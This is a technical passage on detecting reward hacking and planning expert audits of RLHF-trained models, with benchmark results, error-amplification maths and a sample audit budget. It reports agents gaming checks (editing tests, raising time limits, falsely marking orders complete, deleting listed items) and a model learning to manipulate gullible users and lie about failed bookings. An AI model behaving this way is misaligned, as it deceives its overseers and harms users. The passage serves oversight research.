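| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training made every policy much worse than the original. In the insulin simulation, the penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the original policy and one trained on the true reward, while the penalty on action probabilities closed none of it. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on states and actions closed only 11% of the gap. These figures use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward for each method, so developers who lack the true reward could get worse results.

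Comparing whole episodes is mathematically equivalent to comparing single steps for an ordinary chatbot, whose complete response counts as one action. The two comparisons can differ for an agent that uses tools, because its actions change what it encounters next.

Comparing visited states can still miss a harmful combination of steps, because an occupancy measure is an average over steps and does not record which steps occurred in the same episode. For example, Agents A and B have the same occupancy measure unless the state includes whether the other copy exists.

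### Judging episodes alone or in groups

Nobody can read every episode of a widely used agent, so developers often use a language model to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task. The model can judge each episode alone or compare several.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (January 2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, compared judging trajectories one at a time with judging them in groups. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding trajectories averaging about 26 messages each. Of these, 249 are benign and 268 contain hacks such as modified tests or a raised time limit. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. Most of the improvement in identifying the type of hack came with groups of five, and groups of ten added little.

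The "detection rate" is the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for hacked and benign trajectories, rather than the share of hacks that the model caught. On the full set, tossing a coin would score about 50% and calling everything benign about 33%, so a score of 45% suggests that the model flagged too few trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case, since everything it flagged was a hack but it missed most of the hacks.

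The models also did much worse on hacks that depend on meaning. When they detected a mechanical hack, such as a changed test, they scored 0.6 to 0.95 at identifying its type, compared with 0 to 0.4 for hacks that require understanding the context, such as using leaked information. People did well on both kinds. The models often treated a hack as acceptable because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, which is the same mistake that makes user approval unreliable as a reward.

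The models saw complete trajectories in both conditions, so the gain came from comparing episodes. It does not show that whole episodes are better evidence than single steps. The comparison worked better when more of the episodes in the group were benign. If most episodes contain the same hack, the hack may look like normal behaviour, just as a network learns a consistent labelling error as if it were a rule.

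There are other reasons for caution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, following instructions to include or avoid particular hacks, although three software engineers then checked them. Deshpande and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

### Newer tests of automated judges

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined TRACE with other collections and had six inexpensive models judge 5,021 responses and trajectories one at a time. The best AUC for telling hacks from benign examples was 0.962. But the four strongest models with complete results were right on only 76% to 83% of the trajectories from TRACE and MALT (a collection of agent runs from the evaluation organisation METR), compared with 88% to 96% on the other sources. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources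 differ in length, subject and labelling as well as in tool use.

These results cast doubt on the low scores for single trajectories in TRACE. Llama 4 Maverick, which is older than GPT-5.2, was right on 81% of the trajectories from TRACE and MALT combined. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right on about two-thirds of the TRACE trajectories. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but the gap suggests that the instructions and the threshold for flagging an episode had a large effect. Quan and colleagues did not test groups of trajectories, so their results do not show whether comparing episodes still helps.

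Long episodes are harder to judge because the evidence can be a tiny part of the record. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 169 trajectories that contain hacks. The hacks occurred naturally in 41 of them, and researchers inserted the hacks in the other 128. The median trajectory has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. If a trajectory has 264 commands and only one is a hack, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has less than an 8% chance of seeing it.

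### Telling manipulation from honest failure

A high score for poor work can come from manipulation or from ordinary mistakes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent processes orders and sees a score equal to the share of listed orders that it has marked as complete. Three scripted episodes have the same score and the same true progress:

| What the agent did with six orders | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
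|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six, but three incorrectly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Processed three and marked all six as complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Processed three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

To tell manipulation from an honest failure, Kezendirane replays the recorded actions, undoes the effect of any suspected manipulation and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had raised it. In an honest failure there is nothing to undo, so the score stays the same. The method identifies what the agent did but not whether it was deliberate.

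In 60 episodes, a small Llama model made 14 attempts at manipulation and had 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of the attempts and one honest failure. A simple program with two rules flagged all 14 attempts and one honest failure, but rules like these cover only known tricks. Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, in which the agent adds orders to the list and completes them to raise the percentage. Gemini usually described these actions correctly but flagged none of the 30 episodes, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

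An agent's transcript may also lack the necessary evidence. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 trajectories three times each and was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than guessing. It had the task, the transcript and the final result, but no records from the scoring system. A transcript can show that an agent tried to change a test, while the scoring records show whether the change affected the score.

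### Counting combinations and choosing comparisons

Developers can start with combinations of actions that are harmful together, such as deleting a file and its backup, or changing a test and then reporting that all tests pass. For each combination, they count the episodes that contain every action in it. Suppose an agent deletes backups in 2% of its episodes and originals in 2%. If the two deletions were independent, both would occur in about 4 of 10,000 episodes. If they always occurred together, both would occur in 200, though the rate of each deletion would still be 2%.

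Checking every combination of actions is impractical. An agent with 100 kinds of action has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and the order of the actions may matter too. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to check by how much harm they could do. Once they have identified a harmful combination, blocking it with a rule or adding a fact to the state is more reliable than asking a model to detect it each time.

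A judge can look for harms that nobody has listed by comparing about five episodes of the same task. Some should come from a trusted source, such as a person or an earlier version of the model that developers have examined closely. If all five come from a new version that hacks most of the time, the unusual episode may be the honest one.

Developers should save the final state of the files and the scoring system's log along with the agent's steps. They can then replay a suspicious episode and test whether undoing one action changes the score. Even with complete records, they cannot always determine the true reward, because two worlds with different true rewards can produce identical histories.

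## Deciding how many expert checks to make, and when

Expert checks are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to make and when. Training affects both decisions because it makes some errors far more common. Finding a flaw that appears in 1% of a model's outputs before training can take 299 checks at that stage, but only four after training.

### How training multiplies a rare error

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces output y, π(y) the probability under the new policy, r(y) the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

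Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. Liu and colleagues give the solution, which takes three steps to derive:

1. Since r(y) = β · ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into −β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))).
2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so that these probabilities add up to 1. The objective is then β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π\*(y)).
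3. The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π\*, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.

Training thus multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose 1% of outputs have a flaw that raters mistake for a merit, so the reward model scores them 5β too high. All outputs deserve the same score, and the rest receive it. The average error is only 0.05β, but exp(5) is about 148, so the flawed outputs' share after training is

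0.01 · 148.4 / (0.01 · 148.4 + 0.99) ≈ 60%

Training often stops before it reaches the best policy, so 60% is where the share is heading and not necessarily where it ends up.

A small bias among raters is enough to cause this. With β = 0.1, a lead of 5β is 0.5 points, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the flawed output that lead when raters prefer it 62% of the time. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons would hardly help, because only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed output.

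Reducing the reward model's average error does not solve the problem. Suppose it scores a share p of outputs higher than the rest by β · ln(1/p). Training multiplies their probability by 1/p before rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, so their share becomes 1/(2 − p), which is always above half. For one output in a million, the lead in score is 13.8β, but if all the outputs are equally good, the average error is only 0.000014β. If the favoured outputs are worse than the rest by D, the reward model must overrate them by D more to produce the same lead. The average error still shrinks towards zero as p does, but the trained policy loses at least D/2.

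Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalizes departures from the starting model.

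A useful bound has to include how far the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the error in the trained policy's average reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error before training)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy's outputs and the reward model's training data. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.5β and the first factor is about 6, so the bound is 3β. The actual error is 60% of 5β, which is also 3β. Developers can't calculate the first factor in advance, because it depends on the policy that training produces.

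A policy can also exploit errors in the reward while staying close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose errors above t points have a probability of 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 1/t gains at least about one point of average reward without any real improvement. Its divergence from the starting model is about 0.006 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. Penalizing divergence works much better when errors have light tails and are independent of quality. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

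Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones because the policy can't learn to produce them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy on mathematics problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

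### From shares to sample sizes

If a share q of outputs is flawed and a check always recognizes the flaw, n random checks miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Finding at least one flawed output with 95% confidence therefore takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), rounded up

| Flawed before training | Lead in score | Average error | Flawed after training | Checks before | Checks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
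| 1% | β | 0.01β | 2.7% | 299 | 111 |
| 1% | 3β | 0.03β | 17% | 299 | 17 |
| 1% | 5β | 0.05β | 60% | 299 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 10β | 0.001β | 69% | 29,956 | 3 |

The flaw in the last row has the lowest average error and the highest share after training. Finding it before training would take more checks than almost any developer could pay for, but three checks are enough afterwards. Developers should therefore spend most of their budget for finding exploitable errors on checking the trained model's outputs before its release. Checks before training are still worthwhile for common flaws, since finding one then saves a training run.

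Each check should use a different prompt. In simulations with three data sets of people's judgements, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A second label on the same item still helped, but less than the first.

### Why old checks expire

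Even a thousand flawless checks of the starting model's outputs provide little information about outputs that it almost never produced. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that reward models have a similar limitation. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the version that best fits the trained model's outputs, even with unlimited data.

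One method gives old comparisons more weight when the current policy is more likely to produce both responses. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without new labels, but it cannot replace new checks. In the example, training makes flawed outputs 60 times as likely and other outputs 0.4 times as likely. Among 10,000 old comparisons, about one would be between two flawed outputs, and it would carry 36% of the total weight. If the rater overlooked the flaw, reweighting would only make that mistake count for more.

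Collecting new feedback after each round of training improves results, though with diminishing returns. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The gap between the learned reward and the larger model's reward narrowed but did not close, and most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Training the learned reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Because the larger model's verdicts counted as correct by definition, the experiment could not test whether new rounds would correct a bias that real raters share.

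A checker can also become less reliable as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They caution that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

Developers can also build expert checks into training. In an experiment on arithmetic by Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, training on an exploitable reward model reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. Verifying a random 5% of responses raised it to 98%, the same as verifying all of them. The method corrects the predicted reward whenever a response is verified:

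reward = prediction + (verified result − prediction) / 0.05

Suppose a wrong answer has a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. It receives 1 if it isn't verified and 1 − 20 = −19 if it is. With 5% of responses verified, its average reward is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−19) = 0, so the model no longer benefits from the exploit, as long as it cannot tell which responses will be verified. However, arithmetic has clear answers, and 5% of all training responses could be far too many for human experts to check.

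### When experts err too

If experts recognize a flaw only 80% of the time, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373 before training and from four to five afterwards. False alarms cause more trouble. If experts also object to 2% of good outputs, then before training they correctly flag 0.8% of all outputs and wrongly flag about 2%, so about seven in ten flags are false. After training, fewer than one in 50 flags is false.

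Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical testing that also works for experts. If a flawed output gets a flag with probability s and a good one with probability f, then

true share of flawed outputs = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here experts flag 2.78% of outputs before training, so the formula gives (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1%. Developers can estimate s and f by giving experts cases with known answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of cases changes, as long as s and f stay the same. Training can break this condition by producing flaws that are harder to see.

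If experts miss a flaw for the same reason the raters did, s may be no higher than f. No number of these checks will then reveal the flaw, so developers need a different kind of check.

### Errors that affect only some users

A model can learn a harmful behaviour that most users never encounter. Suppose the flaw in the example earns its extra 5β only with 2% of users and does not occur with anyone else:

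| Where developers look | Checks before training | Checks after training |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 14,978 | 249 |
| Affected users only | 299 | 4 |

Training raises the share of flawed outputs in the group to 60%, but those are only 1.2% of all outputs. Checking each group separately therefore takes far fewer expert checks to find the flaw, provided developers choose the right groups. The policy can treat users differently only based on its input, so developers should look there for possible groups.

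In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% were gullible and rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage these users while behaving appropriately with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

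The countermeasures were only partly effective. Adding general safety data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. In a booking task, when another model filtered out problematic conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. The GPT-4o update five months later and the study of rated Claude conversations support the concern about user ratings, but neither showed a model targeting a minority of users, so the evidence for such targeting still comes from simulation.

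### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers also have to decide how much to spend on good labels for training. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways of dividing a fixed budget. A good label cost $1 in a fictional currency, and a cheap one from a small language model cost $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones, and found three regimes:

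| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only cheap labels |
| $256 to $512 | Both kinds |
| $1,024 or more | Only good labels |

A small budget buys too few good labels for a model to learn from, so cheap labels work better. Good labels are the better choice on a large budget, because errors in cheap labels limit how well the model can do. In between, a mix works best because the model can learn most of the task from cheap labels and be corrected with good ones. In the best mix for a budget of about $257, cheap labels made up roughly 90% of the labels and about half of the spending. The budgets at which the best choice changes depend on the task and the model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on one test after about ten good examples, so good labels may be worth buying for more capable models even on a small budget.

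Several successors try to choose labels more selectively:

- Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score how trustworthy each cheap label is and train only on the better ones. In several domains, the resulting models matched or beat models trained on correct labels.
- Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, learn how to divide a budget between correct labels and pairwise preferences.
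- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) recommends first setting aside money for human labels, then using similar human-labelled examples to guide cheaper labels from language models. Any systematic error in the human labels could spread this way.

High average accuracy still leaves room for rare, exploitable errors, so good training labels do not replace an audit. For measuring an average, however, cheap ratings are useful. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, have a cheap rater judge every case and an expert recheck a random share, then use the differences to correct the average. If the cheap rating costs c and the expert check C, the best share to recheck is

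√((c/C) · E / (V − E))

where V is the variance of the experts' ratings and E is the mean squared difference between the two raters. If E is almost as large as V or larger, experts should rate everything.

Experts should check cases more often where the cheap rater is less reliable, at a rate proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If the rater is wrong on 16% of one kind of case and 1% of another, experts should check the first kind at four times the rate of the second. Developers have to estimate these error rates, and a cheap rater can be confidently wrong, so experts should also check some randomly chosen cases of every kind.

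### A full audit of the coding assistant

Suppose the developers of a coding assistant have $20,000 to audit one major training run. Assume that an expert check costs $50 and a rating by an AI judge $0.50. They could divide the money like this:

| Stage | Expert checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test the experts on known cases | 40 | $2,000 |
| Check the starting model | 60 | $3,000 |
| Check three versions saved during training | 60 | $3,000 |
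| Check the trained model in five user groups, with 1,000 AI ratings | 100 | $5,500 |
| Check the outputs that training favoured most | 40 | $2,000 |
| Re-examine flagged cases | 30 | $1,500 |
| Check edits three weeks after release | 60 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **390** | **$20,000** |

The audit tests the experts first because every later result depends on them. They receive 20 good edits and 20 with planted flaws, such as deleted tests and silenced errors, without knowing which are which. If they catch all 20 flaws, their detection rate for flaws of this kind is above 86% with 95% confidence. If they miss several, the developers should improve how the checks are done before using the remaining ones. Experts see the full record and rerun the original tests on a separate machine.

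Sixty checks of the starting model give the developers a 95% chance of finding a given flaw that affects at least 5% of edits. They would need 299 checks, three-quarters of the budget, to have the same chance of finding a flaw that affects 1%, and would still miss most of the rare flaws that training can make more common. They choose the edits to check at random, because a consistent labelling error can look normal in the training history.

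During training, the developers check 20 outputs from each of three saved versions. Twenty outputs are enough to find a flaw that has spread to 14% of outputs, well before it reaches 60%. The developers space the versions by how far the policy has moved from the starting model instead of by time, because errors grow with that distance. If the experts confirm a serious flaw, the developers stop training, correct the reward and return to a version saved before the flaw spread.

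The developers spend the largest share of the money on checking the trained model before release. They form five groups based on information the assistant can see, such as whether the project has tests or the user appears to be a beginner. In each group, the AI judge rates 200 edits and experts check 20 of them at random. Twenty checks per group can reveal a flaw that affects 14% of that group's edits, even if the flaw is rare overall.

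The AI ratings make the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise. Suppose 10% of edits are bad and the judge disagrees with the experts on 4% of edits. According to the formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues, experts should then recheck 9%, close to the 10% in this plan. If the groups are equally large, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if the same money paid only for expert checks. If the groups differ in size, the developers weight each group by its share of use.

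Another 40 checks go to the outputs whose probability has risen most compared with the starting model. In the example, flawed outputs became 60 times as likely, so they would rank near the top. Real improvements would rank there too, so experts have to judge each output. The developers leave these cases out of the failure rate because they did not choose them at random.

With a false alarm rate of 2%, the 320 ordinary checks would produce about six false alarms, so a second expert re-examines each flagged case. Unflagged cases get only one check so that the budget covers more of them. Experts make the last 60 checks three weeks after release, when more bugs have surfaced. These checks cover randomly chosen edits, including those from users who never complained.

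Even if the 100 random checks of the trained model find no flaws, up to 3% of all edits could still be flawed, and up to 14% in any one group. Those rates may be acceptable if the flaw is clumsy code, but not if it is deleted data. Lowering the upper limit for one group to 5% takes 59 checks, and a rule that blocks the deletion may take less work.

Developers can use the experts' verdicts to correct the reward, but they need fresh checks to test the next version. A team that releases a version every five hours could not fully audit each one. It could check four random outputs from every release, which would usually reveal a flaw that affects more than half of the outputs, and pool each day's checks, about 20 in total, to look for less common flaws. It would run a full audit whenever the policy had moved far from the last version that passed one.
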